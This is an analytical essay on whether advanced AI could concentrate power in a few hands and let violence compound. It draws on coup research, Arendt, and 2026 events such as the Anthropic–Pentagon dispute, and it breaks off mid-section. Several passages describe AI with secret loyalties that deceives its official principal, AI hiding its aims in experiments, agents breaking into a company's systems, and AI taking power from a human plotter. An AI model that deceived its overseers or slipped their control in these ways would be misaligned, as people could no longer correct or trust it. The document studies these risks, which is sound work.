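# Advanced AI, the concentration of power, and whether violence could compound

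## The question and the terms it needs

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that advanced AI could place armies, police forces and industry under the command of a very small number of people. This argument easily leads to a more alarming claim, that the violence these people could order would grow exponentially, with each round preparing a larger one. "Advanced AI" here means AI that matches or surpasses top human experts in most of the work that matters for running an economy, a state or an army. The term excludes today's systems.

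There is an existing literature on the first claim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of what could follow if AI progress sped up sharply, presents the most extreme version, in which almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. The second claim has much less support in the literature. "Exponentially compounding violence" is not an established term and has no settled definition, so anyone who uses it needs to explain what is growing, and in proportion to what.

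Other writers have proposed similar ideas. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes harms from AI, including disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power, that interact and so do more damage together than each would alone. But the damage need not grow at any particular rate, and the harms need not include violence. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, claims that the number of people one person could harm has grown exponentially. By its rough figures, a person with a rock could harm about five people, a person with a bomb a few hundred years ago about a hundred, and a person with a nuclear weapon in 1945 about 250,000.

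That series shows growth in the capacity to harm, meaning the harm an actor could do with the weapons and personnel it has. The harm that actors in fact do can follow a different course for decades. Nuclear arsenals grew enormously after 1945, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The 1945 figure is also somewhat misleading because it refers to a lone person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a problem profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses that number to show how many people a large undertaking has needed until now. The capacity to harm 250,000 people belonged to a government rather than any individual, and the government had it because a great many people were willing to do the work. Much of the argument about AI is about whether machines could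 replace those people.

### Power, coercion and violence

Violence means deliberate physical harm to people, measured by deaths and injuries unless the text says otherwise. Coercion means getting people to comply by threatening harm, whether or not the harm is done. In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) gives the example of a criminal who takes a pocketbook at knifepoint and can count on unquestioning obedience. If the victim hands it over, nobody is physically harmed. Similarly, a population that obeys armed drones without a shot being fired suffers a great deal of coercion but no violence, as measured by deaths and injuries.

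Power is the harder term. The sociologist Max Weber defined it, roughly, as the chance of carrying out one's own will within a social relationship despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a post by Stead and Hobbs on the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, draws on Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Arendt quotes Weber's definition as an example of the tradition she opposes. His definition implies that a gunman has power over his victim, which Arendt denies.

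For Arendt, power is the human ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group keeps together, so to say that someone is "in power" is to say that a certain number of people have empowered him to act in their name. Violence depends on implements, which multiply a person's natural strength and, in their last stage of development, can substitute for it. Power therefore always needs numbers of people, while violence can, up to a point, manage without them. The extreme form of power is all against one, and the extreme form of violence is one against all, which nobody can attempt without instruments. Arendt grants that power and violence usually occur together. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* (Bernstein, 2011) defends the distinction on the same terms, holding that the two concepts are distinct, even antithetical, although power and violence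 are frequently combined.

Besides defining terms, Arendt makes the empirical claim that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, she observes, but this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use them. In the Hungarian revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours. Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who relied more on their organised solidarity with one another than on superior means of coercion.

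The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, reads the remark as foresight about AI and drone warriors in the hands of authoritarian regimes. That reading is generous, because the remark takes up one sentence and Arendt got the forecast from the engineer M. W. Thring, who expected robots to make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, they have not. The conditional claim still stands, though. If force stops requiring people, her reason for thinking that every ruler needs supporters no longer applies.

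The man with the button can destroy, but he may not be able to govern. Arendt holds that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it". From here on, "power" has Weber's sense, because a ruler who can kill anyone who disobeys will often get his way, whatever else he lacks. "Support" refers to what Arendt calls power.

### When power counts as concentrated

Under the definition in Stead and Hobbs, a concentration of power is extreme only if it meets three conditions. First, AI must enable a single actor or a small group to acquire economic, political, military or ideological power. Second, the actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become so entrenched in the structure of society that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

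Hadshar's only condition for calling power extremely concentrated is that a small number of people have "the power to make all of the important decisions about the future". The 80,000 Hours profile predicts that such power would become entrenched, because those who hold it would probably try to keep it and could use AI to secure their regime. But entrenchment is not part of the definition; it is a likely consequence of extreme concentration and a reason to think it bad.

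Suppose a clique takes control of every major government and falls ten years later. Hadshar's definition covers this case, but Stead and Hobbs's does not, unless one can argue that ten years is long enough to count as entrenched. Hadshar's definition is stricter in another way, because it requires control over all important decisions. A coup in one country, even a very powerful one, doesn't meet it, because no single institution today makes all of those decisions. Hadshar treats such a coup as a possible step toward that level of control.

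Both thresholds are a little too high for the question of violence, because a contest for control could kill a great many people before anyone's position became permanent or global. Concentration of power therefore means here a situation where very few people can make the decisions that bind everyone else, and no one can stop or remove them. This definition leaves open how long the situation lasts.

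None of these definitions requires violence. In Hadshar's scenario of a fictional United States, the executives of two AI companies come to steer a government council by 2035. Their AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members learn. The executives could seize control outright but never need to. If that is possible, anyone who argues that concentrated power leads to mass killing needs further premises and should state them.

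### The argument in five premises

Put together from its scattered parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Few people will hold the capability that advanced AI provides.
2. Force will no longer need many willing people.
3. Violence, or the means of violence, can feed on itself.
4. Nothing stops the growth early.
5. The result is catastrophic.

The first two premises sound alike but are independent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from a research organisation, supports the first: a few company executives or officials could gain exclusive access to AI that excels at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack. The second concerns the people a ruler would otherwise have to persuade or pay. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that automating key state functions could, in the longer run, reduce the human buy-in needed to seize or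 consolidate power. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described a single leader commanding ten million autonomous drones, as reported in Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone army*. If a dozen rival groups each owned an army that needed no soldiers, the second premise would be true and the first false. The reverse would hold if one company owned the best AI in the world but still depended on human crews.

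The third premise uses the word "exponentially", which means growth in proportion to what already exists. The premise applies to either violence or the means of violence, and the two cases have different consequences. If violence itself leads to more violence, deaths mount directly. If only the means multiply, with factories building more factories and drones building more drones, the result is a very large arsenal, and the argument still needs a reason why anyone would use it. A defender could offer conquest or fear of a rival, but the argument has to include that step, because evidence about production is not evidence about killing.

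People who make the argument seldom state the fourth premise. Exponential growth in a finite world eventually stops, so the dispute is over whether it stops before or after the damage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* names two possible brakes: capabilities may spread, which could help to preserve checks on power, and progress in fields that favour the defender could even make the world more stable. The first brake also counts against premise one, but a critic who relies on it has to accept the risks of many actors having the capability.

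How much harm premise five requires depends on what "catastrophic" means. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count an outcome as existential only if it involves human extinction, a collapse from which no viable civilisation can recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A war that killed hundreds of millions but left survivors able to rebuild would not meet that definition. Most people would still call it a catastrophe, and the argument is alarming even on that weaker reading.

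Their more useful point is that each transition on the way to disaster requires its own evidence, and support for one does not carry over to the rest. For example, someone who gives each of the five premises a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 17 per cent. But a premise that can come true in several ways is harder to refute. Violence might compound through weapons production, conquest, fear or escalation, and refuting one of these routes leaves the other three. Each premise is therefore tested separately below, and the third is tested separately for each route.

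### People who direct AI, and AI that acts for itself

The five premises are compatible with two cases. In the first, a person such as a president, general or company executive directs AI systems that work as intended, and the harm comes from what that person wants. In the second, which writers on the subject call AI takeover, the AI pursues its own goals against the wishes of the people who built it. The first case is the main subject here.

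AI takeover and human misuse call for different remedies. AI that reliably does what its operators want might protect against a takeover, but it is also exactly what a would-be dictator needs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human misuse can begin with a system that is working as intended, and can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy. The 80,000 Hours profile notes, however, that people could be less willing to attempt a power grab with an AI's help if they fear it might turn on them.

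According to the same profile, the distinction is not clean, and many scenarios will involve some of both. War is a clear example. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes it as human conflict that escalates to large-scale violence, with AI systems involved in it or provoking it, such as a nuclear war that AI monitoring sets off. People choose the conflict, and AI systems may affect how far it escalates. This report covers such cases, but it discusses AI systems that set out to conquer for themselves only where the comparison helps.

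### What AI can do in late 2026

Most of the argument concerns AI systems that do not yet exist, and it is hard to judge how far off they are. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants.

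On 20 November METR followed with a broader test of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains in the skills that AI research needs and growing difficulty in measuring them. The gains are uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been quickest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, which is rarely possible when commanding an army or a state.

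In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that even the measured gains carry over to ordinary work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his finding and METR's are about different companies and could both be right.

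All of this evidence is about software and research, so it bears on how quickly one developer might pull ahead, and hardly at all on robots, factories or weapons. Business Today reports that armies already use AI to support intelligence analysis, targeting assessments and planning operations. The army of ten million drones remains theoretical, and modern forces still rely on human soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order.

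## Who would hold the capability

The argument's first premise is that few people will hold the capability that advanced AI provides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to use that capability to seize a state. Foreign governments could also steal or subvert the systems, and AI agents could act without orders. As of late 2026, each of these five still lacks something essential.

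| Candidate | Controls in late 2026 | Lacks | Route to command of force | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | Legal command of the armed forces; power to buy, ban or restrict AI | AI that can replace soldiers and officials | Military AI that puts the leader's orders above the law | Courts, legislatures, officers and officials who refuse |
| Military commanders | Troops, weapons and some purchasing of autonomous systems | Legal authority to rule; the ability to build leading AI themselves | The same flaw, lower in the chain of command | The head of state, other units, their own soldiers |
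| Leaders of AI companies | The most capable models | Armed force and legal authority | Secret loyalties in military AI, hacking, or a private force | Governments, staff, rival companies |
| Foreign governments | Their own forces, spies and developers | Lawful access to another state's systems | Theft of models, secret loyalties, hacking of weapons | Security teams, counter-intelligence, bans on suppliers |
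| AI agents without orders | The tools and accounts they can reach | Weapons and computers of their own | Control of networked weapons, or a human plotter who trusts them | The people who run the computers, if they notice in time |

A head of state starts closest to the goal because he already legally commands the army, though he would still need many officers and soldiers to cooperate if he turned it against the constitution. The US president has also begun to organise the government's dealings with AI developers around a small group. In October, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence would lead a new body that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the body's task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead.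 This arrangement does not give the president ownership of the models.

Fewer military commanders may soon control more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), an unsigned article that relies on The Intercept and a Pentagon memo, reports that the command must be established by 1 October 2027, with its own staff, budget and purchasing authority. In the same speech Hegseth described weapons that carry out attacks without human intervention and confirmed plans to cut the posts for generals and admirals by about a fifth, according to the Romanian outlet Realitatea's *Elon Musk, rol-cheie la Pentagon*. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, so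 it recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage one. The new command does not yet exist, so nobody can say how much it will control.

Leaders of AI companies have the best models but no troops. Davidson and his co-authors describe four ways someone could gain force through military AI: exploiting a flawed command structure, relying on systems with secret loyalties, hacking the systems, or quickly building a private force in secret. The first three require the state to have already deployed autonomous forces widely, which has not happened.

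Some company leaders take part in military planning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Project Meridian* that Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the politician Newt Gingrich have 120 days to study America's future wars for the Pentagon. Turse (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that the arrangement invites conflicts of interest. Their role is advisory, and a court has already intervened. In November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to keep the project's records and called its activities "entirely opaque", according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

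Theft and subversion by a foreign government have opposite effects on concentration. A government that steals a copy of a model leaves the owner with the original, so one more actor holds the capability. Subversion can put the same weapons under someone else's control. Governments have some defences against subversion. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes US restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as part of a wider use of supply chain powers against security risks.

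The remaining possibility is that AI systems hold the capability themselves, with no human in charge. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR described in a report that August. Commanding an army would take far more than breaking into a company's computers. Forethought suggests a less direct path, in which a human stages a coup with AI that only appears to share his aims, then loses power to the AI.

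### Why access might narrow

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to the best AI to narrow twice, first between projects and then within them.

They give three reasons why the capability could be concentrated in a few projects. First, they cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by early 2027, and they compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly, since a developer pays a huge sum before serving anyone and very little for each extra customer. Second, once AI can do the work of AI researchers, the first project to use it that way could improve faster than its rivals. Third, a government might merge the projects, either to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states or to pool computing power. A US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A project with a long lead could extend it by buying more chips,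 lobbying to restrict competitors or sabotaging them.

These reasons differ in how much concentration they would produce. High costs leave only a few rich companies able to compete, and these can still keep one another in check. Only a runaway lead in research or a government-led merger could plausibly leave a single project.

Control of the most capable AI can narrow to a few people within each project even if several companies have equally capable models. In 2025 many employees could use models with few safeguards, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. Davidson and his co-authors expect companies to limit access as models become more dangerous, but they doubt that the limits would bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use by saying that it made him more productive. Heads of state and military leaders could justify the same demand by citing national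 security. AI would also replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs, leaving senior leaders in charge of a vast AI workforce. Outsiders might not know how capable that workforce was, because as of April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

Secret loyalties would connect such a company to the army. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its official principal, such as a defence ministry, while serving someone else. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most likely beneficiaries, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also benefit. Relying on one supplier increases the danger, because many systems could share the same hidden flaw and the supplier might be the only organisation with the expertise to find it.

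How likely this is depends on whether inspectors can keep up with AI's ability to deceive. Researchers have shown that AI can hide its aims in experiments, but Davidson and his co-authors describe the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They thought it would have been very difficult at that time to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They accept that detection will improve too, but worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its models and data. This is a reason for concern about future systems, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built a secretly loyal system for an army.

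### From the best AI to control of a state

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three ways an advantage in AI could become political power.

- In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. This could be a military coup, or it could rely on a cognitive advantage so large that its holder persuades or outmanoeuvres everyone else.
- Economic forces could make a few people so rich that they can sway institutions or bypass them. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after citizens, who work, pay taxes and may rebel. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, much of that reason would go, and elections might come too slowly to matter.
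- Epistemic interference means the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. Misinformation and very fast change could both contribute.

Hadshar reports that experts disagree about which of these matters most, and she is particularly worried about them combining. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier, and a confused public is less able to resist either. Only a power grab has to involve taking control of an institution illegitimately, and even that could succeed through persuasion. We can therefore infer very little about violence from evidence that power may concentrate through wealth.

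### The frontier in 2026

By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, according to Forethought. On the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on 7 September 2026, and by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model led alone. A lead can evidently last only weeks, but the same few companies are competing for it. This supports the argument from cost, though it gives no sign so far of a leader that nobody can catch.

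Access to the models best at hacking narrowed in 2026. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for the US Congress, that in April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and on the same day it gave the public Fable 5, a model of the same class that it had made safe for general use. Fifty organisations are many more than the handful of people in the coup scenarios, and the public waited only about two months for a comparable model. But if AI research sped up, a two-month delay could mean a much larger gap in capability.

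The same episode also showed how much a government can control access to models it does not own. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department reportedly barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to the two models. Anthropic switched them off for all customers and restored them only after the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Most figures on automated research come from the developers. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, so the number deserves some caution. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern" that can do a few days' work on a well-defined task, while people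 still set the priorities. METR's November finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is better evidence because it came from outside the company.

Faster research does not by itself reduce the number of projects with access to the capability. If Anthropic and OpenAI both double their pace, the leader may be no more months ahead than before, though each month will contain more progress. The argument holds only if one project accelerates much more than the others or starts accelerating well before them. The researchers whom automation is supposed to remove are also still involved in the work at both companies.

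The US government has not merged the American AI projects. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The main result of that approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

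The promises were given deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December they are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

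The accord is a weak check on concentrated power. It is voluntary, and the companies hire their own auditors. The controls are meant to catch models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which would help against agents acting without orders, but none of the milestones deals with an executive who uses an obedient model for his own ends. The accord may still matter later. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) observes that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

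### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute raised the question of who decides how an army may use AI. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the defence department to use it for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

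In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that AI made possible new kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law did not address.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the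 designation treated it as a threat.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The contractor ban threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its own defence contract, which Harris and Cho put at $200 million when the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year.

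Two courts then reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down the contractor ban and one of the two designations. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read the second statute as requiring a reasonable judgement of risk, but not malice by the supplier. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute required malice. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can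 Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

The defence department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

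Neither decision gives a company control over what the army does with AI. Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers but objected to the punishment. There is a good case for keeping control over military uses of AI with the government. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A chief executive with a veto over weapons would also hold unelected power over the armed forces, which the literature on AI-enabled coups warns against.

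Allowing "all lawful uses" restrains a government only where a legislature has passed a law, and Anthropic complained that the law on domestic surveillance had fallen behind. The company's refusal did not leave the department without AI. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Competition keeps any one company from monopolising the capability, but it also makes each company's refusal easier for a government to ignore.

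### Why power might stay distributed

Power is far more dispersed today than scenarios of total control suggest. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one per cent, according to 80,000 Hours, and the people who hold power now will fight to keep it.

Hadshar also lists ways AI itself could spread power. Developers may shift spending from training models to running them, which would let more companies reach the frontier. Commercial competition may keep giving ordinary customers better models, and AI could make governments more transparent or help large numbers of people express their preferences directly. The research feedback loop might also fail to start or stop quickly, allowing rivals to catch up. This last possibility is more likely if Naam is right to doubt how far benchmark gains carry over to real research.

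Regulation could also help. Even without a general law on frontier AI, American judges struck down the contractor ban and ordered that Project Meridian's records be preserved, within a few months of each other. Both rulings depended on officials obeying them, and a leader with an army of machines might be less inclined to obey.

Hadshar accepts that society might adapt to advanced AI and defend itself successfully, but she replies mainly that progress could be too fast for institutions built for a world that runs on human labour. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that competition between companies does not determine who has access to advanced AI within each company. Their argument still applies if many companies are at the frontier, though they consider the risk significantly higher if there is only one project.

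The evidence from 2026 suggests that developers will keep competing, at least in the short run. It gives less reason to expect broad access within each developer. Companies and officials have already restricted dangerous models for good reasons, which would also justify tighter restrictions on more capable ones. A handful of executives and officials could therefore gain far better AI than everyone else, even if none of them had a monopoly. The first premise is plausible for advanced AI, but the evidence from 2026 does not establish it.

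### Spreading access and exposing its use

Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, so that no small faction has them alone, and buying military AI from more than one provider. The Pentagon has partly followed the second recommendation by bringing eight companies onto its classified systems. Using several suppliers offers some protection if one supplier's AI is secretly loyal to that company's head, but much less if all the systems openly obey a president. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put the same "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

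Audits would look for secret loyalties in models, their training data and the code. An auditor needs deep access and strong AI of its own to find them, and it is not clear that an auditor hired by the company would get either. Davidson and his co-authors also want security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with a model.

To improve transparency, the same paper recommends that companies share information about what their models can do, how the models should behave and what they use their computing power for. That information has to reach someone who can act on it, such as Congress, but Defense Daily reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House, and work with it, when Congress asks them for information. Legal protection for whistleblowers would offer another channel, but a company that had automated its research would have few employees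 left to report anything.

A more general objection is that most of these checks on companies give new powers to governments. Officials who can inspect a model, restrict its release or exclude its maker can use those powers for their own ends, and the head of state is one of the most likely plotters. To reduce this danger, Forethought wants technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and it advises against a single national project unless centralisation is necessary to reduce other risks. Hadshar warns in the 80,000 Hours profile that badly executed plans could backfire, and that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

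Davidson and his co-authors answer that no leader could remove certain safeguards alone, such as terms of service that the technology itself enforces. Anthropic's technology did not enforce its limits on the defence department in this way. A company that built such limits into its model would face a legal problem, because the appeals court counted a developer's influence over its model as a source of risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send updates. Under that ruling, the more effectively a company can hold a government to its terms, the stronger the government's grounds for excluding the company.

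## What changes when force no longer needs soldiers

The second premise of the argument is that using force will no longer require many willing people. Until now, a ruler who wanted to clear a square or seize a parliament has needed thousands of people to drive the trucks, close the roads and shoot, and some of them may refuse. If machines did this work and obeyed him without reservation, he would no longer face that risk.

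Forethought says an AI workforce has a "singular loyalty" when it openly obeys one person or a small group above the law. Unlike a secret loyalty, this requires no deception, and it could arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots will carry out his illegal orders, including orders that amount to a coup.

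In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a widely reported version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. An autocracy with powerful AI would not face those limits. He imagined millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. His main fear was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

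Dario Amodei gave the smaller and more famous figure, ten million drones, on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon moved to blacklist his company, Anthropic. According to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he asked his interviewer to suppose that one person or a small group coordinated a drone army of that size, and said the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". Salon (2026) quotes him saying that the constitutional protections built into the American military depend on people who would, one hopes, disobey illegal orders.

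Amodei does not rule out such weapons for democracies. He told CBS News that the United States might need a drone fleet because its adversaries will have one. He also argues in the essay that a balance between several AI powers would not protect the citizens of those powers, since each government could still repress a population that had no powerful AI of its own. If he is right, what the second premise describes can do harm even where the first premise is false.

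The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have accused Anthropic of spreading fear to influence regulation. Their complaint is about motive, but a more serious gap in Amodei's case is that he says little about how often soldiers have refused orders or what difference it made.

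### Coups as a guessing game among soldiers

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, gives the most detailed account of how soldiers decide whom to obey when someone attempts a coup. It draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Earlier writers had treated it either as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election among officers.

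Suppose one commander wants a coup to succeed and another prefers the government, but both would rather end up on the same side than fight each other. There are then two stable outcomes, one in which both join the coup and one in which both stay loyal, and their preferences alone don't determine which occurs. If each believes the other is about to join, both will join, including the one who dislikes the plotters. This is why plotters rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, the coup will succeed.

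In Moscow in August 1991, Soviet military leaders supported a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarises Singh's explanation of why they failed. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army, partly through false reports, that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

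Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh pushes it too far. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, which leaves out the German and Japanese coups that Orbach has studied. Ideology mattered in both countries. German officers who plotted in July 1944 believed that soldiers would not follow them while Hitler was alive, and the Japanese revolt of February 1936 failed once the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress it. Beth Rabinowitz adds in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

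Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their own men alive. This changes the usual argument about conscience, because it means soldiers can restrain a plotter even if they have no moral objection to him. He can never be sure what they will do. An army of machines with singular loyalty would remove that uncertainty. The machines would not have to guess what the others would do, and a rumour of mass desertion would have no effect on them.

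It is less clear whether such coups would be bloodier. Coups usually kill few people, and Singh's interviews suggest this is partly because officers will not sacrifice their subordinates for a lost cause or fire on fellow soldiers. Two factions with machine armies would have less reason to hold back. But a plotter who controlled all the machines might meet no armed resistance.

### Supporters, taxes and strikes

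A ruler still needs support after taking power. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, which distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support keeps the ruler in office. The coalition is large in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may consist of a few generals, security chiefs and rich businessmen.

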